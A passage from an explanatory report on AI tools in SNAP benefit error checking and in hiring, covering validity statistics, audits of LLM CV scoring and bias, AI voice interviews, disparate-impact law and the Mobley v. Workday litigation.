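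David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had made 17,500 reviews in three months. Blake reports that these reviews identified $150,000 in potential errors, which would be about $9 per review. But Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes Knezek as saying that the $150,000 came from about 1,500 case reads, or about $100 per read. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case.

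The $150,000 is small compared with the problem. *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) reports that the state's payment error rate was 9.53% in fiscal 2024 and 9.89% in 2025, and that it could cost the state $300 million a year. If that $300 million is the 10% share of benefits that a state with such a rate must pay, Michigan distributes about $3 billion in benefits a year and makes nearly $300 million in payment errors. However, the $150,000 may understate what MiCARA achieved, since a mistake in a monthly payment can continue for many months if nobody notices it.

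Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that gives each SNAP case a risk score, so that caseworkers can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. SAS says the product helped them find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. If those overpayments had continued for a year, they would have totaled about $1.6 million. SAS's figure doesn't include underpayments, so it doesn't show whether the tool also finds families who are getting too little. Nevada says the system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, but to be sure of that, the state would have to check the denials that nobody appealed.

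West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully operational in early 2027. New York City is trying out an AI tool that points out mismatches before a worker submits a case. Stratman reports in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits* that about 70 staff are testing it for unintended consequences before the city uses it more widely.

Florida has the most at stake, because its error rate was just over 15% in 2024 and it could lose nearly $1 billion in federal support. Lawmakers set aside $4 million for a company that would use machine learning to review eligibility decisions and get the rate below 6%. Garcia points out in *Florida may hire an AI vendor* that the short instructions don't make clear whether the software would only flag cases or also decide them. Lawmakers also cut a request for nearly $50 million to modernise the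 old system that processes applications. If that system causes many of the errors, an AI reviewer will keep finding the same kinds of mistakes without preventing them.

### The states' case, and how to test it

The states have a reasonable argument for these tools, since staff can read only a small share of cases by hand. Knezek told senators the AI tool would let Michigan scan every case before paying, the news site Michigan Advance reported. When staff catch a mistake before payment, it also helps the family, which might otherwise have to repay the money. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions.

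The Dutch tax authority also checked claims early to spare parents large repayments and had staff make the decisions. SNAP won't necessarily have a similar scandal, since the American tools look for payment errors and a flag need not lead to an accusation. But good intentions and a human decision-maker are not enough to show that a tool is safe. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has asked the state for proof that MiCARA works, including on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English.

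A state could get much of this evidence from a blind test. Suppose a tool flags 2,000 of 20,000 cases. The state picks 500 flagged and 500 unflagged cases at random and gives them to experienced reviewers without saying which were flagged. The reviewers find errors in 150 of the flagged cases and 50 of the others. The tool's precision is then 30%, three times the error rate among unflagged cases, so it helps staff decide where to look. But it would have caught only about 600 errors and missed about 1,800. If the state had reviewed only flagged cases, it might think it had found most of the errors.

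The reviewers should record whether each error was an overpayment or an underpayment, and whether wrong flags are more common for some groups, such as people who applied in another language. The state would also need to know how long flagged families wait for their benefits, and how many eligible families it turns away after a flag, because the payment error rate doesn't count families who are wrongly turned away. Florida's lawmakers have already ordered monthly reports on SNAP errors and their causes, where the state could also publish these figures.

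## Whether hiring tools measure ability to do the job

A hiring score predicts how someone would do in a job they haven't started. To judge whether a tool works, an employer needs to know whether it gives the same person the same score twice and whether people with higher scores go on to do better work.

### Reliability and validity

A tool is reliable if it gives the same result when it measures the same person again. A tool that ranked applicants by height would be very reliable, but not valid for choosing accountants, because height doesn't predict how well someone does the job.

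Researchers usually express validity as the correlation between people's scores and their later performance. A correlation of 0 means scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

An unreliable score can't have high validity, because part of it is chance. Suppose an AI model's scores would have a validity of 0.42 without any random variation, but two runs on the same CVs correlate at only 0.5. The validity of a single run is then 0.42 × √0.5, or about 0.30. Averaging four runs would raise it to about 0.38. Averaging wouldn't help if the model consistently scored something irrelevant to the job.

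### How many decisions are wrong at a given validity

A validity of 0.3 is easier to understand as a number of mistakes. Suppose that half of all applicants would succeed in a job, and the employer selects the half with the highest scores. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and are related in the usual way (a bivariate normal distribution), the share of selected applicants who succeed is:

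share who succeed = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Here *r* is the validity, and the arcsine is in radians. For *r* = 0.3, the share is about 60%. Out of 1,000 applicants, the employer selects 500, of whom about 300 succeed and 200 fail. It also rejects about 200 people who would have succeeded, or 40% of the suitable applicants. If the employer had picked 500 people at random, about 250 would have succeeded. The tool adds about 50 good hires, but about 400 of the 1,000 decisions are still wrong.

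The formula comes from treating applicants as points scattered around the centre of a circle, with every direction equally likely. One line through the centre separates high scores from low scores, and another separates success from failure. If validity is zero, the lines cross at 90° and half of the high scorers succeed. The angle shrinks as validity rises, and at a validity of 0.3 it is 72.5°. Unsuccessful high scorers fill that angle, which leaves 107.5° of the high scorers' 180°, or about 60%, for those who succeed.

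Validity would have to reach about 0.71 for 75% of the selected applicants to succeed. An employer can also raise the success rate by selecting fewer people. With a validity of 0.3, about 71% of the top tenth would succeed. But if 500 of 1,000 applicants were suitable, the employer would then hire only 71 of them and turn away the other 429.

### Structured interviews and other methods

For two decades, the standard estimates of how well hiring methods predict performance came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of these were too high. The table compares the two sets of estimates and uses the formula above to show how many selected applicants would succeed if half of all applicants were suitable and the employer selected half.

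| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Selected applicants who succeed (2022 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Life-history questionnaire scored from data on past workers | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Test of conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 57% |
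| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The estimates fell mainly because the newer ones include a smaller adjustment for applicants who weren't hired. A follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), explains that about 80% of the underlying studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had usually hired them by some other method, so their scores on the new test varied almost as much as applicants' scores would and needed little adjustment. Earlier reviews nevertheless applied the large adjustment that suits studies of applicants. Other researchers have objected that studies of current employees sometimes need a substantial adjustment too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only for unusual cases in which an employer hired very few of its applicants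 and used a method that closely resembled the test.

The best methods tend to be specific to the job. A structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, has more than twice the validity of an unstructured one. Years of experience predict very little, although employers can easily use them as a kill question. A minimum may still make sense for a job that needs someone already trained.

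These are averages, and results vary a lot between employers. The validity of structured interviews is between 0.18 and 0.66 in about 80% of settings, which means that between 56% and 73% of selected applicants succeed. The estimate for cognitive ability may also be out of date. An analysis of 113 studies from this century found a lower validity of 0.23, possibly because modern jobs involve more teamwork than the manufacturing jobs in older studies.

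Employers can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six common methods together have a validity of 0.61, or 0.56 without the cognitive ability test. At 0.61, about 71% of the selected applicants would succeed.

None of these estimates covers AI. The life-history questionnaire is the closest equivalent to a learned CV score, because researchers score it by checking which answers were more common among good workers. Its fairly high validity suggests that information about someone's past can be useful if an employer fits the scoring to performance data. An LLM that scores a CV without such data may be doing something quite different.

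### An audit of AI models that score CVs

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested whether general-purpose AI models can recognise which CVs suit a job. The audit covered 13 free versions of eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, as they were in mid-2025. Companies have since released newer models, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's versions score CVs.

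Webster wrote three fictitious CVs, each for a real type of vacancy:

- a senior finance manager applying to be a finance director at PepsiCo, who was highly qualified;
- an HR manager from a retail store applying for an HR job at a Fortune 500 company, who was reasonably qualified;
- a bank's call-centre team manager applying to be a senior vice president in American Express's fraud division, who was underqualified.

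Three recruitment professionals ranked the CVs in that order, giving them average scores of 76, 55 and 33 out of 100. Webster then asked each AI model to act as an experienced recruiter and rate the CVs from 1 to 100, using a new chat for each rating. The models saw each CV under 18 different names, and also with the name removed.

To test reliability, Webster submitted each CV three times under every name and six times with the name removed. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the CVs. Ten of the 13 models had a correlation above 0.75, which researchers usually consider good.

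A model with a high intraclass correlation can still make errors near a cut-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an excellent correlation of 0.95, but its scores for the same CV typically varied by about 6.5 points between runs. With a cut-off of 70, an applicant whose scores averaged 73 would fall below it in about a third of runs.

The choice of model could affect a CV's score more than chance. With the name removed from the underqualified CV, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it an average score of 62.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 33.3. Ten of the 13 models gave it more than 60. A cut-off that works for one model could therefore let through almost everyone or almost no one if an employer switches to another.

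### The mismatch and keyword tests

Webster next had the models score each CV for the two jobs it didn't fit, such as the HR manager's CV for the finance job. A competent model should give much higher scores to the CVs that match the job. For the HR job, GPT-4o, the standard free ChatGPT model at the time, gave the HR manager 83, the call-centre manager 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89.

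The last test used two CVs from a restaurant worker applying for the finance director job. Neither showed any finance experience, but one included finance terms in absurd contexts. For example, the applicant had overheard conversations about working capital while delivering food, and had once watched a former finance director draw a diagram on a napkin.

| Model | Intraclass correlation | Variation in scores explained by whether the CV matched the job | Restaurant CV | Restaurant CV with finance terms |
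|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 0.96 | 79% | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.96 | 73% | 10 | 15 |
| Copilot Quick Response | 0.90 | 72% | 25 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 71% | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT (o4-mini) | 0.82 | 67% | 10 | 15 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.87 | 65% | 10 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 52% | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.88 | 50% | 10 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 38% | 10 | 30 |
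| Perplexity Sonar | 0.77 | 31% | 15 | 35 |
| LeChat Medium 3 | 0.77 | 24% | 10 | 25 |
| LeChat Magistral | 0.29 | 7% | 10 | 89.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.08 | 0% | 15 | 92 |

Two models clearly failed the keyword test. The finance terms raised the restaurant worker's score by 77 points with Grok 3 and by almost 80 with LeChat Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral. An applicant could have moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top by adding words they didn't understand. The other 11 models scored the CV at 45 or below.

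Grok 3 also clearly failed the mismatch test. LeChat Magistral's result is less certain. Webster reports that matching explained only 7% of the variation in its scores, but also that matching CVs scored 37 points higher on average. These two figures seem incompatible on a scale of 1 to 100.

These tests set a low standard. A model that can distinguish a waiter from a finance director may still be unable to identify the better of two finance directors. Webster also used only five CVs, three office jobs and one set of instructions, and did not test the specialised products that large employers buy. But an employer could run the tests on its own tool in an afternoon, using CVs for its own vacancies, and should repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model.

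### Why a tool that cannot tell applicants apart looks fair

Grok 3 gave the finance and HR CVs an average score of 92 under every group of names, and an audit of those scores for racial or gender bias would have found none. But the model also gave 92 to the underqualified candidate when the name was missing, so the equal scores mostly show that it wasn't distinguishing between applicants. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality".

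A common fairness test uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. A tool can do well on this test without identifying suitable applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for 500 jobs, and half of each group is suitable. The tool gives everyone a score of 92, so the employer breaks the ties at random and hires about 250 men and 250 women. The impact ratio is about 1, the best possible result, but only about half of the people hired are suitable, the same as if the employer had chosen at random without the tool.

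A tool that accurately picked the best 250 men and the best 250 women would have the same impact ratio as one that picked 250 of each from the same applicants using irrelevant scores. An auditor can tell the two tools apart only by checking whether their scores relate to the job.

A hiring tool can have a low intraclass correlation because it barely distinguishes between applicants, even if it scores each one consistently. Grok 3 gave almost everyone the same score, which left hardly any differences between CVs for a second run to reproduce. This produced an intraclass correlation of 0.08, which is why Webster describes Grok 3 as unstable. But its scores for a given CV varied by only about 3.6 points, less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so an employer that simply ran the tool twice would have found it very consistent.

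### Personality predictions and facial analysis

Some older tools built specifically for hiring also had reliability problems. Humantic AI and Crystal predicted people's personalities from their CVs or online profiles. In 2022 Rhea and colleagues submitted the same people's information in different forms and compared the results. According to Webster, they found that the predictions varied substantially after changes unrelated to the job. Crystal, for example, often produced a different profile from a PDF than from the same CV in plain text.

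Fixing the file-format problem wouldn't have made these tools good at choosing employees, because even proper personality tests predict job performance only weakly. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.21 for conscientiousness and 0.11 for extraversion. Guessing someone's personality from their CV would probably predict performance less well than a test.

HireVue, a US company that sells video interviews, used to include applicants' facial movements in its scores. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the practice to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. It said its research showed that the visual data no longer added significantly to its predictions now that software for analysing language had improved. It continued to score what applicants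 said. The research was the company's own, so outsiders can't tell whether the facial data was ever much use, or how many applicants missed out on a job because of it.

### A field experiment on AI interviews

Structured interviews have the highest validity of the methods that Sackett and colleagues compared, but they take too long to use with thousands of applicants. AI interviewers could make them practical at that scale. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large experiment that tested one with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European firms.

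The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. A human recruiter interviewed applicants in one group, an AI voice agent interviewed those in another, and applicants in the third could choose between the two. The agent ran on an LLM but followed the company's interview guide. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

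The main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants who had no choice of interviewer. These are the results per 10,000 applicants:

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 870 | 973 |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 |
| Share of starters still employed after a month | 82% | 82% |

Applicants with an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be employed a month later. These results are strong because random assignment made the groups comparable. They also include the AI interviews that went wrong. About 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the AI had technical problems in 7% of cases.

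The higher offer rate alone doesn't prove that the AI interviews led to better choices. Recruiters could see who had conducted each interview and gave AI-interviewed applicants higher scores, so they may simply have become less strict. If so, a smaller share of their offers should have led to lasting employment, but 56% of offers after AI interviews led to at least a month's work, compared with 53% after human interviews.

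The extra employees came from more offers and from more people turning up after accepting one. Once people had started, the two groups were equally likely to stay for a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes people who started after an AI interview as 6% more likely to stay, but the study's 6% figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

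The AI interviews may have worked better because they were more consistent. Human recruiters and the AI had the same guide, with up to 14 topics, but half of the AI interviews covered at least ten, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human recruiters more often ended interviews early because an applicant lived too far away or didn't meet some other requirement. When reviewing AI interviews, recruiters also relied more on the language test and less on their own rating of the interview, so the AI's questions may not explain all of the improvement.

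Jabarian and Henkel measured whether new hires stayed for a month. Retention matters in an industry where up to 60% of workers leave each year, but it is little evidence of how well they did the job. A later version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), reports that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. Neither version can show how the roughly 90% of applicants who received no offer would have performed. The comparison does show that human interviews missed people who would have stayed, because for every 10,000 similar applicants, the AI group had 80 more who were hired and stayed a month.

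The experiment tested the AI as an interviewer while humans still judged the applicants, so it doesn't show that employers can let AI score interviews or reject people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also notes that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best. He took an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended, but the company had no role in the analysis.

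Other experiments leave out more people. *Better Together* (2025) describes one in which an employer invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. The researchers then varied whether recruiters saw the AI's report on a candidate. This tests the report fairly, but only for the quarter of applicants who completed the interview. If there were good candidates among the other 3,215, an employer that required the interview would lose them before a recruiter considered them.

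### CV screening that learns about unfamiliar applicants

A CV-screening program that learns only from past hires will keep choosing applicants who resemble them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed an algorithm that sometimes chooses unfamiliar kinds of applicants in order to learn about them.

The algorithm estimates each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, then adds a bonus that is larger when the estimate is less certain. In an invented example, it puts Anna's chance at 12% and adds only 1 point, because the company has interviewed many people like her. It puts Ben's chance at 10% but adds 5 points, because the company has interviewed few people like him. The algorithm picks Ben, who scores 15 to Anna's 13. If people like Ben do badly in interviews, their estimate and bonus both fall, and the algorithm stops choosing them. If they do well,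 the company has found a group of good applicants that it used to overlook.

The researchers tested this on past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. MIT Sloan reports that the company received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months and rejected roughly 95% of them after reading the CV. Of the applicants who passed that stage, only 10% accepted a job. The algorithm selected people with a better chance of being hired than those the company's recruiters had chosen. Conventional algorithms without the bonus also improved on the recruiters, but chose a less diverse group.

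The company had never interviewed most of the applicants, so the researchers had to estimate how those applicants would have done. One of their methods used differences in how lenient recruiters were. If chance decided which recruiter read a CV, some borderline applicants got an interview only because they had a lenient one. Their results suggest how similar applicants with strict recruiters would have done. The method is less informative about applicants whom even the most lenient recruiters rejected.

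This study measured whether the company hired someone, which depends on its interviewers' opinions and on whether the applicant accepts the offer. If the interviewers preferred confident talkers to good workers, the algorithm would learn to find confident talkers. The study therefore shows that software can reduce wasted interviews, but not that the people it chooses do better work. It also simulated the algorithm's choices rather than using them in real hiring decisions.

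An earlier experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill, which Jabarian and Henkel cite, provides some of this missing evidence. A technology company interviewed a random selection of the applicants an algorithm had rated highly, including some its human screeners would have rejected. The applicants the algorithm chose were more likely to pass the interviews than those the screeners chose, and were more productive once hired. Because the algorithm could overrule the screeners, the company saw how some applicants the screeners would have rejected performed, but it learned nothing about applicants both had turned down.

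## Unequal rejection by race, sex, age and disability

A hiring tool can be better than chance at picking suitable applicants and still reject suitable people from one group more often than from another. Regulators and lawyers usually check for this first by comparing the share of applicants the tool selects from each group, because an employer can count selections without knowing how anyone would have done in the job.

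### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 1,000 men and 600 women apply to a company, and its software puts forward 200 of the men and 84 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 14%, so the women's impact ratio (their rate divided by the men's) is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70.

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination. Under this rule of thumb, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method harms the group. The company in the example would have to put forward 96 women to reach 0.80.

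The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. It also ignores the number of applicants. If ten men and ten women apply and a company picks five men and three women, the ratio is 0.60, which fails the rule, though luck could easily explain a difference of two people. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply and the company picks 10% of the men and 8.5% of the women, the ratio is an acceptable 0.85, but luck can't explain why 1,500 fewer women go forward. The guidelines therefore also allow statistical tests.

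The result also depends on whether the employer measures each stage or the whole process, and whether it compares pass rates or rejection rates. If women's impact ratio is 0.85 at each of three stages, every stage passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.61. If a kill question removes 2% of men and 10% of women, women are five times as likely to be rejected, but their impact ratio is 0.92.

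### Equal selection rates with unequal errors

An impact ratio of 1 doesn't show that a tool is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose an employer's software scores transcripts of recorded interviews with 1,000 native English speakers and 1,000 non-native speakers. Each group has 300 suitable applicants, and the software selects 300 people from each. Because the non-native speakers' transcripts contain more mistakes, the software selects 240 of the suitable native speakers but only 150 of the suitable non-native speakers. It wrongly rejects 20% of the suitable people in the first group and 50% in the second.

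A tool can have the same error rates for two groups and still select one group less often, if a smaller share of that group is suitable. For example, 500 of 1,000 applicants in one group might be suitable, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A tool that finds 80% of the suitable people in each group and wrongly lets through 10% of the rest would select 450 people from the first group and 310 from the second. The impact ratio, which is the second group's selection rate divided by the first's, would be 0.69.

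A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool makes more mistakes about one group.

### How bias gets into a hiring score

Amazon began building a tool to score CVs in 2014, Reuters revealed in 2018. Its programmers trained the tool on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women colleges. Amazon edited the software to ignore these terms but couldn't rule out that it would find other ways to tell men from women. The tool also favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon abandoned the project, and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

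A proxy is a seemingly neutral fact that is related to membership of a group, such as a verb that reveals an applicant's sex. Webster lists postcodes, universities and use of language as other examples. A gap in employment can be a proxy for illness or for having raised children.

Bias can also come from the employer's definition of success. Suppose a company trains its software to look for applicants who are likely to stay at least five years. If mothers often left because the company offered no part-time work, the software may give lower scores to women who would do the job equally well. Removing names and sex from the data wouldn't correct this.

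### What happens when researchers change the name on a CV

In a name-swap audit, researchers submit the same CV under different names, so any consistent difference in results must come from the name. Researchers tested human recruiters this way long before LLMs existed. When Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Webster describes an experiment in which Black graduates of universities such as Harvard and Stanford got only about as many replies as White graduates of much less selective ones. So a biased tool could still be an improvement on some recruiters.

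Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers and measure how similar two texts are. They put 120 names on over 500 real CVs, compared them with job descriptions in nine occupations, and treated the most similar CVs as selected. White names had a statistically significant advantage over Black names in 85% of tests, and Black men fared worst. Each test compared whole groups of CVs, so the 85% is not the chance that a White applicant would beat an identical Black applicant.

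Other researchers tested chat models, which write out a score or a decision. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) asked several to rate real applications for teaching jobs in an American school district. An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs. Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview an applicant, and included details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture.

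| Audit | Who did better | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | White people, and men more often than women | White names ahead in 85% of tests, female names in 11% |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Women and non-White applicants | Slight |
| An and colleagues | Women; Black men did worse | 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired |
| Rozado | Women | Chosen in 57% of pairs |
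| Karvonen and Marks | Black applicants and women | Up to 12 percentage points in interview rates |

The findings probably conflict partly because the studies tested different types of model. Companies train chat models to avoid offensive and discriminatory answers, while the models that Wilson and Caliskan tested mainly measure similarity. Webster reports that An and colleagues think this training may have corrected or reversed simple gender bias without removing the bias against Black men.

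The size of the bias also depends on the task. The models Rozado tested had to choose between two well-matched candidates, so even a slight preference could decide the result. When they scored each CV separately, the advantage for women was negligible. In the comparisons, the order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender, with the models choosing the first candidate 63.5% of the time. An employer that asks an LLM to compare candidates should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

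In the simplest version of Karvonen and Marks's test, telling the models not to discriminate prevented bias. That instruction stopped working when the researchers added the company details and said that the employer would accept only the top 10% of applicants. The researchers could still reduce the bias to below 2.5 percentage points by finding and neutralising the parts of a model's internal calculations that represented race and gender. Most employers can't do this because they have no access to a commercial model's internal calculations.

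Webster's own audit found no consistent direction of bias. Some models scored a CV lower with any name that suggested race or gender than with no name, and others favoured different groups for different jobs. Several of the models that seemed fair had also failed the competence tests. Together, the six audits show that an employer can't know which group a tool will favour without testing it with the employer's own instructions. A preference for women or Black applicants is no defence, because US law also protects men and White people from discrimination.

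Name swaps also miss some kinds of bias, because a tool that ignores names can still penalise career breaks or attendance at a university with mostly Black students. To detect this, researchers need results for real applicants. Webster cites a study by Kassir and colleagues of about 400,000 candidates, whom 26 employers assessed with 60 job-specific models. The impact ratios were 0.93 for Black and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with White candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. All are well above 0.80, and the designers had built fairness into the models from the start. But the researchers worked for the company that sold the system, and impact ratios don't measure whether the models were equally accurate for each group.

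### Accents, speech and disability

Interview software that scores applicants' spoken answers must first turn the speech into text. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of American speakers. The systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, but gaps can remain. Sheard (2025), who studied the use of hiring software in Australia, cites one vendor's error rates of under 10% for native speakers in the United States and up to 22% for non-native speakers from China.

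These figures measure how many words were transcribed wrongly, so they don't show how many applicants lost a job as a result. A missing "the" would hardly matter, but an engineer whose technical terms come out as nonsense could get a much lower score. An employer could measure the effect by having someone correct a sample of transcripts, then comparing the scores of the original and corrected versions.

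LLMs can also penalise applicants for mentioning a disability. Glazko and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to compare a CV with an improved version that added an award, a scholarship and other achievements connected with disability. The improved version should always have won, but it came first in only about a quarter of 60 trials. When the researchers told the model to avoid prejudice against disabled people, the improved version won 37 of 60 trials, but only three of ten when the disability was autism and two of ten when it was depression.

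Other barriers come from the format of the assessment. A timed game may measure how fast someone can move a mouse, even if the job doesn't require that speed. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. She had asked for a person to caption her video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, Intuit refused, and later rejected her with advice to practise "active listening". Both companies deny discrimination, and HireVue says Intuit didn't use its AI scoring in the interview.

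The impact ratio is little help in such cases. Disabled applicants' needs vary widely, many don't tell employers about their disability, and a tool that works for most of them may be impossible for a blind applicant to use. The Americans with Disabilities Act deals with this by protecting individuals as well as groups. An employer must make reasonable adjustments and can't use a test that screens out a disabled person unless the test is related to the job.

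### Discrimination with and without intent

iTutorGroup, which provided online English lessons to students in China, set its hiring software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). One applicant discovered this by applying twice, changing only the birth date, and getting an interview only with the more recent date. The EEOC sued in 2022 on behalf of more than 200 rejected applicants. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023, so no court ruled on the facts.

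Rejecting people because of their age is intentional discrimination. A score learned from data seldom contains such an obvious rule, so applicants usually have to rely on disparate impact. This means that an apparently neutral rule or tool harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of an employer that requires its workers to lift 100 pounds. The rule excludes more women than men, so the employer must show that the job requires lifting that much.

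The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black people at a higher rate than white people, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991.

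A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) explains. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the unequal result. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective method that does less harm. With AI, even the first step is difficult, because applicants often don't know that an employer used a tool.

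### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and says he was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections arrived within hours, and that Mobley's CV names Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race.

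Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company was not an employment agency, since it didn't recruit candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent if they had delegated to it their traditional job of advancing and rejecting applicants (summarised in Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims continue.

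In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group, called a collective. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low standard of proof at this stage. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave the people affected uninformed.

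The rulings of 2026 mostly concerned which laws apply. In March Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reports, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled otherwise. In June she let the plaintiffs use California's discrimination law for applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. She also let a claim proceed that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it. By early July she had refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley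 v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminates. A judge considering whether to dismiss a case asks whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. Workday says the allegations are false, and that its technology considers only qualifications and not race, age or disability (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). This is a denial that the software uses those traits directly, but it does not address the allegation about proxies.

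On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday says the case concerns three different features, which two companies built and each customer can switch on or off. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most people in the collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data didn't include it.

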